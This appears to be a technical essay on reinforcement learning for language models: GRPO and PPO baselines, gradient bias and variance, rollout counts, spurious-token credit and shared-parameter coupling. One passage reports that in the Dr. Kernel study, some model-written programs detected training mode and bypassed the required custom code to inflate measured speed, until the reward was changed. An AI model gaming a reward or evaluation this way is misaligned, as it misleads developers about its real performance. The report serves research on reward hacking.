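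Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's expected update for a question is the gradient of the success probability $p$ multiplied by a positive number. At every group size, that number depends only on $p$ and the group size, apart from the small constant in the denominator. It scales every token's average push for that question by the same factor, so the opening word's average push stays at zero and A's stays larger than B's.

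The factor changes how much one question counts relative to another. For very large groups, it approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 7.1 when it succeeds 2% of the time. A habit that raises the success rate on the harder question by one percentage point then counts as much as one that raises it by 3.6 points on the easier question. In groups of eight, the ratio is only about 1.4, because most groups on the harder question contain no successes. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this weighting to plain accuracy.

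Including a rollout in its own baseline multiplies what a token receives on average by $1 - 1/N$, before any division by the standard deviation. This factor is constant only if the group size $N$ is. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write fast GPU code over several rounds of feedback, points out that $N$ can vary between rounds because some rollouts end early. With 16 rollouts in the first round and 4 in the third, the factors would be 0.94 and 0.75, so the later round would count for somewhat less than it should. Leave-one-out baselines avoid this problem.

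### The Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem

So far, the only reward has come at the end. A valid step may be worth something as soon as the model writes it, and a single final score doesn't show how much each step contributed. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that this doesn't change the expected gradient. If every token has a true reward $r_k$ that nobody can measure, training on the total for the whole response gives the same expected gradient as training on the hidden rewards would. The paper calls this result the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem.

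The proof splits the total at position $t$ (leaving out discounting, which the theorem also allows):

$$R = \sum_{k<t} r_k + \sum_{k \geq t} r_k$$

The text before position $t$ determines the first sum, so the product of that sum and the score at $t$ averages to zero. A method with access to the hidden rewards would use only the second sum. The usual argument for dropping past rewards therefore also shows that keeping them does not change the average update.

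In the theorem, the multiplier for a token is the average total score of all responses that begin with the text up to and including that token. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO replace this average with the score of a single rollout, which is right on average but noisy. A second theorem adds a nearly optimal baseline to reduce the noise. This baseline is the average total score of all responses that share the text *before* the token. The first average minus this baseline is the true token advantage.

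The theorem supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. It holds only if the scorer's total includes the hidden rewards. A program that checks only the final answer awards 1 even when two errors in a calculation cancel out. Its total leaves out the value of valid steps, and averaging can't recover it. The theorem also concerns only the average. He and colleagues expect PPO, and a method of their own that samples extra continuations from intermediate points, to give smoother updates on reasoning tasks if developers can train them efficiently.

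### Whether a prompt-level baseline biases multi-turn training

Several papers from 2026 claim that a single baseline per prompt becomes a source of bias when a model acts over many turns, for instance by calling tools and reading the results. Mishra and colleagues consider GRPO exact for a single answer but biased over several turns, because at every turn it subtracts the average for the original prompt from the total reward. They calculate the bias at turn $h$ as

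$$\text{Bias}_h = \sum_{h'<h} r_{h'} + V(s_h) - V(s_0)$$

The sum is the reward the agent has already earned. The remaining terms compare its prospects now with those at the start. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the bias grows linearly with the number of turns.

The formula correctly measures the error in the estimated *advantage*, but this doesn't imply that the *gradient* is biased. Nothing the agent does at turn $h$ can change any term in the formula, so the error shifts the multiplier of every available action by the same amount, and averaging over the actions removes it. Mishra and colleagues prove the necessary step earlier in their paper, that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state adds no bias. The gap between $V(s_t)$ and $V(s_0)$ also arises between tokens within a single answer, the case in which they call GRPO exact.

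Suppose an agent has earned 3 points by its last turn, and the average total for the prompt is 2. It chooses between methods A and B from the earlier example, with one more point at stake. The true advantages are +0.3 and −0.3, and the bias formula gives $3 + 0.5 - 2 = 1.5$. The average multipliers are therefore both positive, +1.8 for A and +1.2 for B, and even a failed attempt with B gets +1. But the average push on A's logit is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1.8 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.15$, the same as before.

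Li, Cao and colleagues make a similar claim in *RTPO*. They calculate a "cross-state bias" proportional to $V(s_h)$ minus the average reward, and warn that it can reverse the direction of the gradient for a turn. This can happen in a single rollout, but not in the expected gradient. To fix it, they restart several continuations from the same turn and compare them with one another. Their method beat trajectory-level methods by 21.5%, but it also changes how training handles context and outdated rollouts, so the gain isn't evidence that the average-reward baseline was biasing the gradient.

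*MM-Doc-R1* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about long documents, also attributes unstable updates to "high bias" from the initial baseline. It replaces that baseline with an average of the rewards in the batch, weighted by how similar each trajectory is to the one being evaluated. This could introduce bias rather than remove it. The proof that a baseline adds no bias requires the baseline to be independent of the action, but the similarity depends on the whole trajectory, including the action. If successful trajectories resemble one another, for example, a success will have a baseline close to 1 and get little credit.

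In *SocialRL*, a study of multi-turn dialogue, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about GRPO. They prove that GRPO's expected gradient, after correcting for its overall scale, differs from the true gradient only by a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. Their version counts only rewards from the current turn onward, so it addresses the mismatch in value but not past rewards, which the argument of He and colleagues covers.

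Wang and colleagues still chose PPO, because they expect a prompt-level baseline to make the gradient noisier. At the same turn of a conversation, the speakers may be negotiating, making up or close to failure, and a single baseline value can't fit all of these. That is a good reason to want a better baseline, and it may explain some of the instability that the other papers describe. But the proof supports Wang and colleagues on the expected gradient. They don't claim that PPO is unbiased once it uses clipping, or an imperfect critic with $\lambda$ below 1.

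### Where the proof stops applying

A real update uses perhaps 8 or 16 rollouts per question, so "Okay" will usually gain or lose a little by chance in any given step. More rollouts reduce that error, but they don't remove errors caused by an algorithm that departs from the proof's conditions.

Multi-turn systems often depart from them. *RTPO* describes agents that write each turn from a shortened or summarized history, while training recalculates the probabilities from the full history. It also describes systems that update the model on short rollouts while longer ones are still running, so the longer ones come from an outdated policy. *Dr. Kernel* addresses a subtler mismatch, where the software that generates text and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. It discards any sample whose typical ratio between the two probabilities is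 outside 0.999 to 1.001. This stabilized training but didn't by itself raise the best performance on a stricter test of speed.

This kind of mismatch can give filler undeserved credit. In the example of "Now" and "So" after method A, the average advantage is +0.3. If the generating software writes "Now" 60% of the time but the training software calculates 50%, the average push on "Now" is $0.3 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5) = +0.03$ instead of zero. An importance ratio with the right probabilities would remove this push, but clipping the ratio can bring some of it back. GRPO's division by length also invalidates the proof, but for a different reason: it makes the multiplier depend on the rollout's final length as well as its success.

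Even an unbiased update favours whatever raises the reward in training. If most answers in a training set are small whole numbers, guessing one when stuck has a positive true advantage there, though it may be useless elsewhere. The proof rules out an average push only for features that accompany success without affecting it.

*Dr. Kernel* reports that some of the programs its models wrote checked whether they were in training mode and used this to bypass the custom code they were supposed to run, which inflated their measured speed. The trick increased the reward, so its true advantage was positive, and more rollouts would only have estimated that advantage more precisely. The developers instead changed the reward so that a program counted as incorrect if it never ran custom code. During training with this check, the share of such programs fell from about 20% to about 3%.

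## How variance and the number of rollouts affect chance reinforcement

The average update to the probability of a word that doesn't affect success, such as "Okay", is zero only when taken over every rollout the model might write. In a finite batch, one of two such words will usually appear in slightly more of the successful rollouts by chance, and the update then makes that word more likely. The size of this effect depends on how many rollouts include the choice between the two words.

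### Signal and noise for a single choice

Suppose the model picks option A or option B with equal probability, and its chance of success is $0.5 + \Delta/2$ after A and $0.5 - \Delta/2$ after B. As in the earlier example of methods A and B, the baseline is 0.5 and every rollout pushes A's logit by exactly +0.25 or −0.25. The push is upward when A succeeds or B fails, which happens with probability $0.5 + \Delta/2$, so

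$$\text{mean} = \frac{\Delta}{4}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{1-\Delta^2} \approx \frac{1}{4}$$

Averaging over $N$ independent rollouts keeps the mean and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

$$\frac{\Delta/4}{1/(4\sqrt{N})} = \Delta\sqrt{N}$$

Detecting that a choice raises the success rate by 10 percentage points is as hard as telling a coin that lands heads 55% of the time from a fair one. It takes 400 rollouts for the average push toward that choice to reach two standard deviations of the noise, and 40,000 if the choice adds only 1 point. With a single group of 16 rollouts, the average push from the 10-point effect is only 0.4 standard deviations of the noise.

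Training pushes an irrelevant choice with as much noise as a relevant one, but the average push is zero. Suppose each rollout also contains 1,000 irrelevant 50/50 choices of wording. The table estimates how many of them would by chance get a push toward one option at least as large as the average push from a 10-point improvement.

| Rollouts | Signal-to-noise ratio, 10-point effect | Irrelevant choices out of 1,000 that look as good |
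|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 317 |
| 400 | 2 | 46 |
| 900 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,600 | 4 | fewer than 1 |

For a 1-point effect, the same counts take 100 times as many rollouts.

Gradient descent applies every push, however small, including those from results a statistician would discard as weak. With 400 rollouts, the pushes on the 1,000 irrelevant choices have a combined squared length 250 times that of the push on the useful one, so most of the update is noise. Training still works because the useful push points the same way in each batch, while the noise changes direction. After 100 such batches, the useful push has grown 100-fold and the noise about tenfold.

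DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without human-written solutions, generated 40,000 rollouts in about 79 of its 10,400 training steps. A run of that size can pick up even a 1-point effect if the choice comes up in every rollout and the effect stays roughly constant as the model changes. A choice that arises on only one question gets just 16 rollouts each time that question appears, so luck has much more influence.

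### Rare successes, rare choices and large steps

If the model succeeds with probability $p$ overall and picks A with probability $q$, the ratio for a small effect becomes approximately

$$\Delta\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}}$$

Suppose the model is three times as likely to succeed after A as after B. If it succeeds half the time overall (75% after A and 25% after B), it takes about 16 rollouts for the signal to reach two standard deviations above zero. If it succeeds 1% of the time overall (1.5% after A and 0.5% after B), it takes about 1,600 rollouts, of which only about 16 succeed.

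Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, derives a similar rollout requirement for a chain of decisions in which one wrong choice ruins the attempt. If $P$ is the chance that everything after a decision goes right, the number of rollouts needed to judge that decision grows as $1/P$. Suppose the model gets one decision right half the time, then faces ten more that it gets right 80% of the time. By Li's formula, it takes about 33 rollouts that make the correct first choice just for that choice's estimated advantage to equal the noise. With twenty later decisions, it takes about 340. Restarting from the first decision doesn't remove this requirement, because each continuation still has to get every later decision right.

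Rare choices also need more rollouts. If the model picks A only 1% of the time and A adds 10 percentage points to a success rate near 50%, it takes about 10,000 rollouts to distinguish the signal from noise, because only about 100 of them contain A. Li likewise finds that the signal-to-noise ratio from one rollout shrinks in proportion to the square root of the rare choice's probability.

The extreme case is a batch with a single success. The update pushes up the probability of every choice in that rollout, including all 1,000 irrelevant ones, and GRPO multiplies the push by $\sqrt{G-1}$.

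The learning rate multiplies signal and noise alike, so it doesn't change their ratio after a given number of rollouts. But a lower rate means that more rollouts contribute to a change of a given size. Suppose each rollout changes a logit by one tenth of its push. The logit of a choice worth 10 points then rises by 1 after 400 rollouts, while the logit of a typical irrelevant choice drifts by 0.5. With a learning rate ten times lower, the same rise takes 4,000 rollouts and the typical drift is 0.16. These figures ignore how gradients change as the probabilities move. Taking several passes over one batch has much the same effect as raising the learning rate, because it reinforces the same chance patterns without adding new rollouts that could correct them.

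### Longer rollouts

A longer rollout contains more choices but still ends in one result. With 10,000 irrelevant choices instead of 1,000, about 460 would pass the two-standard-deviation mark after 400 rollouts.

How fast the total variance grows with length is a separate matter, and it has caused some confusion. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, corrected a statement Jang had made on a podcast, that treating each token as an action makes training noisier than treating the whole answer as one, because variance grows with the square of length. With a single final reward, the two treatments give exactly the same gradient estimate. If there were reliable rewards for each token, the token-level version would have *lower* variance, because it could drop the rewards that came before each action. Length matters in either treatment, through the standard expansion

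$$\text{Var}\Big(R\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t\Big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{Var}(R S_t) + 2\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(R S_i, R S_j)$$

where $S_t$ is the score of token $t$. There are $T$ variance terms and $T(T-1)/2$ covariance terms. A rollout of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, so if a typical pair had a positive covariance of fixed size, the total would grow with $T^2$. Jang calls this the worst case.

That worst case can't occur in on-policy training with a single reward between 0 and 1, provided the scores stay bounded. A token's score averages to zero whatever text comes before it, so the scores at different positions are uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Multiplying the summed score by the reward can't increase its average squared length. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) states that the variance is therefore at most $CT$, where $C$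 limits the average squared length of one token's score. Covariances between the reward-weighted scores can still be positive, for instance when successful rollouts tend to repeat the same choice, but together they can't raise the total variance above $CT$.

The variance can grow with the square of length when one of these conditions fails. Suppose one parameter controls the choice between "Now" and "So" throughout a rollout, and the generating software writes "Now" 60% of the time while the training software calculates its probability as 50%. The scores then average +0.1 instead of zero, so their sum over $T$ positions averages $0.1T$. The rollout's advantage, positive or negative, multiplies this sum, and that part of the variance grows with $T^2$. Rewards that accumulate during the rollout are another exception. Wei and colleagues cite standard bounds for this case that grow with the cube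 of length.

Measurements fit roughly linear growth in gradient noise with episode length. Wei and colleagues trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions and one reward at the end. They measured the noise scale, which is the variance of the gradient from one rollout divided by the squared magnitude of the average gradient. When episodes were 40 times longer, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 on the simpler task (Pendulum) and from 144 to 4,032 on the harder one (HalfCheetah). The noise scale therefore depended on the task as well as the length. Zhang warns that there is no universal multiplier for length, since the variance also depends on the baseline and on which trajectories the model produces.

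The noise scale $\nu$ also gives a rule of thumb for batch size. For an unbiased method, the expected cosine between the update from a batch of $B$ rollouts and the true gradient is about $1/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction. At a noise scale of 4,032, a batch of 512 gives about 0.34. The made-up example above, with one 10-point choice among 1,000 irrelevant ones, has a noise scale of about 100,000, so a batch of 400 gives about 0.06.

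*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) attributes sudden collapses in long-rollout training to this kind of variance. It describes the summed score as a random walk, so the variance again grows linearly with rollout length. It also reports that group-average baselines still leave the gradient noisy enough for training to fail.

If uniform credit does harm mainly by adding noise, larger batches should reduce that harm. Wei and colleagues tested this on language models by comparing GRPO with PPO at different batch sizes. On mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best PPO variant scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO with batches of 4 and 16 rollouts. With batches of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO matched or beat every PPO variant. On command-line tasks of up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. This is good evidence that much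 of the harm from uniform credit comes from variance. However, the comparison favours PPO because its critic had access to reference solutions or the grading tests, and the command-line result comes from only one training run per setting.

A cruder bound is that a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, so 400 results can't settle 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions about wording. The limit is lower when the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates the limit at under 0.0001 bits per token for rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, and perhaps a hundredth of that for long agent tasks. The limit applies only to the amount of information, though, and the essay acknowledges that knowing whether a solution worked may be far more valuable than knowing the exact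 words of a hasty web comment.

### More rollouts per prompt or more prompts

A developer can enlarge a batch by sampling more rollouts per prompt or by including more prompts. With more rollouts per prompt, the model is more likely to answer a hard question correctly at least once, which gives it a success to learn from. Adding prompts tests whether a habit helps in general.

Suppose checking one's work adds 10 points on average, but the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With $P$ prompts and $G$ rollouts each, the standard error of the estimated average effect is about

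$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{P} + \frac{1}{PG}}$$

Using more rollouts per prompt shrinks only the second term. With 1,024 rollouts, the signal-to-noise ratio for checking is about 2.8 if there are 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each. It falls to about 1.3 if there are 8 prompts with 128 rollouts each, because checking may happen to help much more or much less than usual on so few prompts.

This calculation assumes that what the model learns on one question carries over to others. To the extent that it does, a behavior reinforced by chance persists only if the same coincidence recurs across many prompts.

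Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, varied the number of prompts per update for a 30-billion-parameter model while keeping 8 rollouts per prompt. From 64 to 1,024 prompts, the length of the gradient fell nearly in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size (an exponent of −0.468, where pure noise gives −0.5). So even with 8,192 rollouts, the measured gradient was mostly noise. The decline slowed at the top of the range. Doubling from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts cut the gradient's length to 0.823 of its former value, where pure noise would give 0.707. If the squared lengths of signal and noise add, noise still made up about half the gradient's squared length at 32,768 rollouts.

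Models trained with batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts performed about equally well after the same total number of rollouts, provided the learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size. Many small, noisy steps averaged out about as well as a few large, less noisy ones. Li and colleagues also compared 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each to 64 prompts with 16, and 256 prompts with 8 to 128 with 16, and found similar learning within each pair. But they chose prompts that the model solved about half the time and discarded groups whose rollouts all received the same reward, which removes much of the advantage of a larger group.

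*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) varied only the number of rollouts per prompt, keeping 128 prompts per step and a fixed number of steps. The table shows the peak accuracies it reports for GRPO on a mathematics competition and a broader mathematics test.

| Model size | Rollouts per prompt | AIME 2024 | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 16 → 128 | 16.6 → 18.6 | 64.0 → 69.4 |
| 4B | 16 → 64 | 20.4 → 24.7 | 62.2 → 66.2 |
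| 8B | 16 → 64 | 27.6 → 27.4 | 66.4 → 64.2 |
| 14B | 16 → 64 | 31.1 → 40.1 | 74.4 → 77.4 |

Sampling four to eight times as much improved three models but not the fourth. Smaller sweeps also favour larger groups. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports 88.5% accuracy with 32 rollouts per prompt and 86.1% with 8, over three runs each, although its own method, which adjusts the number of rollouts, reached 88.9% with an average of 5.8. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), models trained with groups of 32 learned most from a given number of questions, but smaller groups worked better when compute was limited.

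*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison, which used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test 8 to 2,048 rollouts per problem and 32 to 1,024 problems per batch. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off, at around 512 on the easier problems, which the untrained model solved 30% to 60% of the time. On these problems, varying the rollouts per problem changed the validation score by 9.2%, and varying the number of problems per batch changed it by 1.9%. On hard problems, the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%.

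The calculation above would favour more prompts, so averaging out noise in shared habits can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues point to interference, in which an update that helps on one problem hurts on another. With 8 rollouts per problem, the model's success rate fell to near zero on some problems it had solved at least 30% of the time. With 128 rollouts, progress was more even across problems. On hard problems, larger groups mainly helped the model solve ones it had not solved before.

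The size of the training set still limited how much additional rollouts helped. With 6,000 problems, validation scores kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem. With 500 problems, they stopped improving at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. More rollouts give a more precise estimate of what works on the training problems, including what works only on those problems.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, raising the rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512. After about 123 more hours, the model scored 62.85 on mathematics and 62.82 on a set of reasoning puzzles. Continuing with 16 rollouts for 134 hours gave 62.02 and 61.45. The gains are small, and each update with 512 rollouts per prompt also used eight times as many rollouts in total, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of group size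 from that of batch size.

*BroRL* also describes how correct tokens can lose probability by chance. Raising the probability of the tokens in a batch lowers the probability of others, which can include correct tokens that no rollout happened to contain. In its simulation with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, small samples made some correct tokens less likely than at the start, while very large samples made every correct token more likely. The simulation rewards single tokens directly, so it shows the mechanism without the noise of long answers.

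### Implausible tokens in correct answers

Chance reinforcement is easiest to see when the reinforced token is plainly wrong. Models sample tokens at random, so they occasionally produce one that had almost no probability, such as a stray symbol in an equation. If the answer is still correct, that token gets the same positive advantage as the rest, and its factor $1-p$ is close to 1 because its probability $p$ was so low.

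Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, trace unstable training to spurious tokens, which they define as tokens that contribute almost nothing to a correct answer but get a disproportionately large update raising their probability. In practice, they flag tokens that appear in rollouts with a positive advantage, have a probability below 0.2%, and occur where the model's next-token distribution has low entropy. These make up about 0.01% of tokens. STAPO sets their gradient to zero and averages the loss over the remaining tokens.

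The STAPO experiments used models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with 8 rollouts per problem. STAPO averaged 38.2%, 58.8% and 64.4% over six benchmarks, against 30.5%, 56.2% and 60.7% for GRPO. JustRL, the recipe STAPO modifies, is the closer comparison and scored 29.2%, 50.7% and 55.7%. These tests sampled from the model's full vocabulary. With a lower temperature and the least likely tokens cut off, STAPO's lead over JustRL shrank from 8–9 points to 1.6–3.8. This is what one would expect if training had made many unlikely tokens slightly more likely, because removing them at test time would undo much of the harm.

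The claim that 0.01% of tokens *drive* instability is harder to assess. Their average gradient norm was only 16.7% larger than that of likely tokens at uncertain positions, so one token in 10,000 can't account for much of any single update, and any large effect must build up over many. The filter also doesn't measure whether a token helped. The tokens it removed most often included digits and the dollar sign, but also "Wait", "But" and "Since", which can introduce a useful correction.

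Low-probability tokens are valuable as a class. When Liu and colleagues masked all of them, regardless of the model's confidence, results fell below the best baseline. Raising the masking threshold from a probability of 0.2% to 20% cut the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 17.4% to 7.2%.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for errors directly by having Claude Opus 5.5 mark local mistakes in positively rewarded rollouts during the first 50 GRPO updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Each checkpoint they examined had between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens inside marked errors, so the mistakes persisted over that period. The paper gives no total to compare these counts with, and the errors' persistence doesn't prove that reinforcement sustained them.

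They also built an artificial task with 100,000 possible actions at each step, and compared credit based on the whole trajectory's reward with credit based on each step's own reward. Step-level credit always did better, and its advantage grew with longer trajectories, fewer good actions and smaller groups, much as the signal-to-noise calculation predicts.

The TACO method reduces positive credit for tokens whose probability is below $0.01 \times e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was at that point. The less likely the token, the less credit it keeps, down to a minimum of 10%. On average this affected about 1.9% of the tokens in positively rewarded rollouts. Over eight benchmarks and three runs per method, TACO beat GRPO by 2.2 to 3.2 points on four models. Reducing credit for the same share of tokens at random did worse than plain GRPO, which suggests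 that the choice of tokens matters. The size of the reduction also seems to matter, since setting the flagged tokens' credit to zero scored 29.1%, against 31.7% for TACO.

Lou and colleagues also tested STAPO, which beat GRPO by only 0.7 to 1.1 points on their three models. This smaller figure is probably a safer estimate of the gain from masking, though it doesn't refute the original study's result, because the models, test settings and version of GRPO were different. In longer runs of 500 to 600 steps, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising.

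### Why harmless accidents last

A word that has become more likely by chance appears in more rollouts, both successful and failed. If the word has no effect on success, the average update to its logit is still zero, so sampling it more often doesn't reinforce it further on average. But the updates don't tend to reverse the earlier increase either, so the logit drifts at random from its current value.

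The drift also slows as the choice becomes lopsided. With success near 50%, the noise per rollout is $0.5\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the word's probability. This is 0.25 when $q$ is 50% and about 0.05 when $q$ is 99%. A random walk with steps one fifth the size takes about 25 times as long to cover the same distance, so a habit that chance has made nearly universal tends to stay that way. Almost every success will then contain it, so it can look like a cause of success to anyone who doesn't check the failures.

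Slightly harmful habits can also persist. If a word lowers the success rate by one percentage point, training pushes against it on average. But once the word appears 99% of the time, so few rollouts omit it that the push takes about a million rollouts to reach two standard deviations of the noise.

Chance can also determine which useful strategy a model learns. The average update to a token is proportional to its current probability, so if two methods work equally well but chance makes one twice as common early on, that one grows about twice as fast. As it becomes dominant, the overall success rate approaches that method's success rate. The other method then has no advantage over the average, so training stops reinforcing it.

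A penalty for drifting from the original model pulls harmless changes back, but it also holds back useful ones, because it acts on any change in probability whether or not the change affects the reward. Cheng and colleagues kept such a penalty and a bonus for varied output when training on easy problems, but removed both on hard problems because the combination made training unstable.

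## How shared parameters separate distinctive tokens from common ones

A language model uses the same parameters at every position of every rollout, so an update that makes a token more likely in one successful rollout also changes the probabilities of tokens in other rollouts, including failed ones. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* that this sharing turns one reward per rollout into credit for individual tokens. If a phrase appears in both successes and failures, their opposite effects on its probability cancel, while a phrase found mainly in successes still becomes more likely.

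### A token's own push and the pushes from others

Number all the tokens in a batch, and let $g_j$ be the score of token $j$ and $A_j$ the advantage of its rollout. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ over $N$ tokens changes the parameters by $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_k A_k g_k$. For a small step, the change in token $j$'s log-probability is the inner product of this vector with $g_j$:

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\underbrace{A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2}_{\text{own advantage}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle}_{\text{coupling}}\Big)$$

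The first term always has the sign of the token's own advantage. The second adds up the influence of every other token in the batch. An inner product $\langle g_j, g_k \rangle$ is positive if making token $k$ more likely also makes token $j$ more likely.

Computing these products for the whole model is expensive, so Cheng and colleagues approximate them with the last layer, which converts a hidden state $h$ (the model's internal summary of the text so far) into logits. There the product splits in two:

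$$\langle g_j, g_k \rangle \approx \langle h_j, h_k \rangle\, \langle r_j, r_k \rangle$$

where $r_j$ has a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others, minus the model's predicted probabilities. The first factor is large when the model represents the two contexts similarly. For two occurrences of the same token, the paper gives the second factor as $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$. This is 0.81 if the model gave the token 10% both times, and 0.0001 if it gave it 99%. For two different tokens, the factor is usually near zero. Strong coupling should therefore occur mostly between identical tokens that the model was unsure about.

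This simplification leaves out competition between alternatives. Suppose two rollouts reach the same point, where the model writes "Okay" or "Right" with equal probability. The exact second factor is +0.5 if the two words match and −0.5 if they differ. These opposite pushes cancel, so the average push on an irrelevant word is zero.

### Tokens that move against their own rollout

Suppose eight rollouts reach a point where the model chooses A or B with equal probability. Four succeed, with an advantage of +1, and four fail, with an advantage of −1. One success and three failures chose A, while three successes and one failure chose B. Leaving out common factors, the successful rollout that chose A contributes +0.5 to the update for A through its own advantage. The failures with A add −1.5, the successes with B add −1.5 and the failure with B adds +0.5. The total is −2, so A becomes less likely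 even though this rollout succeeded.

When the same token follows identical text in several rollouts, their updates to that token must combine, because the model has only one probability for it at that point. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, in GRPO without division by each rollout's length, tokens in an opening shared by several rollouts in effect receive the average advantage of those rollouts. In their example, the best of six rollouts shares its first three tokens with two rollouts that score zero, and those three tokens get an advantage of −0.22.

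In a training run on mathematics with groups of six rollouts, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared openings. Sharing an opening is easy, because a single shared first word counts. The theorem does not cover the text after rollouts diverge.

Sullivan and Koller regard the negative update to a good rollout's opening tokens as a flaw. They tested its effect on a small model that makes four left-or-right choices. In one setting, the best path scored 1, the other paths with the same first choice scored −1, and all the rest scored 0.7. GRPO never produced the best path in the last 50 training steps. A version that divides each shared token's update by the number of rollouts sharing it produced that path 75% of the time. But GRPO's credit was accurate, since the first choice did lead to poor results under the current policy. GRPO failed because it credits an early choice based on how well the model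 currently continues from it.

Cheng and colleagues looked for reversals across whole rollouts. They trained three Qwen models, with 1.7, 4 and 7 billion parameters, on batches of 128 mathematics questions with 8 rollouts per question, and compared every token's log-probability before and after a step. Nearly half the tokens moved against the sign of their rollout's advantage. Successful and failed rollouts had very similar shares of rising and falling tokens, and the changes were similar in size. When the researchers trained on successes alone, most of the reversals disappeared. The threshold for counting a token as moved was a log-probability change of one millionth, so the count includes many tokens that barely moved.

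To test which tokens cause these changes, they removed selected tokens from the loss, repeated the update and compared a candidate token's probability with the original result. Randomly chosen tokens had raised the candidate's probability in about 50% of cases, while tokens that matched the candidate and had low confidence had raised it in 75%. For tokens that met only one of these conditions, the figure was 43% or 66%, depending on the condition. This is good evidence that identical, low-confidence tokens influence one another, but it doesn't show that the influences of successes and failures cancel.

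Two details limit how far the result extends to ordinary training. The test used plain gradient descent because Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each parameter's update and would hide differences between tokens. The last-layer approximation, which predicts where coupling should be strong, matches the direction of a token's change in the full model only about 70% of the time.

A theorem in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) shows that the log-probability of a whole correct response also rises less, or even falls, when failed responses contain similar prediction errors in similar contexts.

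### The covariance that survives

For any direction $u$ in parameter space, let $m_i$ measure how strongly the summed score of rollout $i$ points along it. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so subtracting the average $\bar{m}$ changes nothing:

$$S_u = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i m_i = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i (m_i - \bar{m})$$

The right-hand side is $G$ times the covariance between the advantage and the feature. If all eight rollouts have the feature to the same degree, the update along it is zero. If three of four successes and one of four failures have it, with advantages of $+1$ for successes and $-1$ for failures, the sum is $3 - 1 = 2$.

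In a small group, a phrase's covariance with success is poor evidence that the phrase caused it. Suppose each rollout contains an irrelevant phrase with probability one half, and four of eight rollouts succeed. The phrase appears equally often in the successes and the failures in only 27% of such groups. In the other 73%, its frequency differs by chance, so this filter does not remove it.

Subtracting the model's expected token counts limits confounding. Suppose the model writes "Great" 90% of the time after choosing a good method and 10% of the time after a bad one. The word will be common in successes even if it contributes nothing to them. For a parameter that raises the logit of "Great" everywhere, $m_i$ is the number of times the word appears in the rollout minus the number expected under the model's own probabilities. After the good method, the expected number is already 0.9, so the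 difference averages zero. Because the model samples each token at random given the text so far, as in a randomized experiment, the covariance in on-policy training reflects a causal effect on the training reward on average. The main problem in a group of eight is chance, which takes many more rollouts to average out.

Subtracting the group average reduces noise mainly by making the multipliers smaller. Cheng and colleagues argue that cancellation reduces noise, because the summed scores of rollouts from the same question tend to overlap positively. But under on-policy sampling, the overlap between two independent rollouts averages exactly zero, because each summed score averages zero. Large positive overlaps between identical tokens offset many small negative overlaps between competing tokens.

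### Do the favoured tokens help?

A smaller or more selective update is useful only if it targets the right tokens. Cheng and colleagues sampled tokens whose probability had risen or fallen and estimated how much each one helped. For each token, they generated 256 continuations from the text ending with that token and 256 from the text just before it. They then compared the success rates, correcting for cases where the model would have chosen the token anyway.

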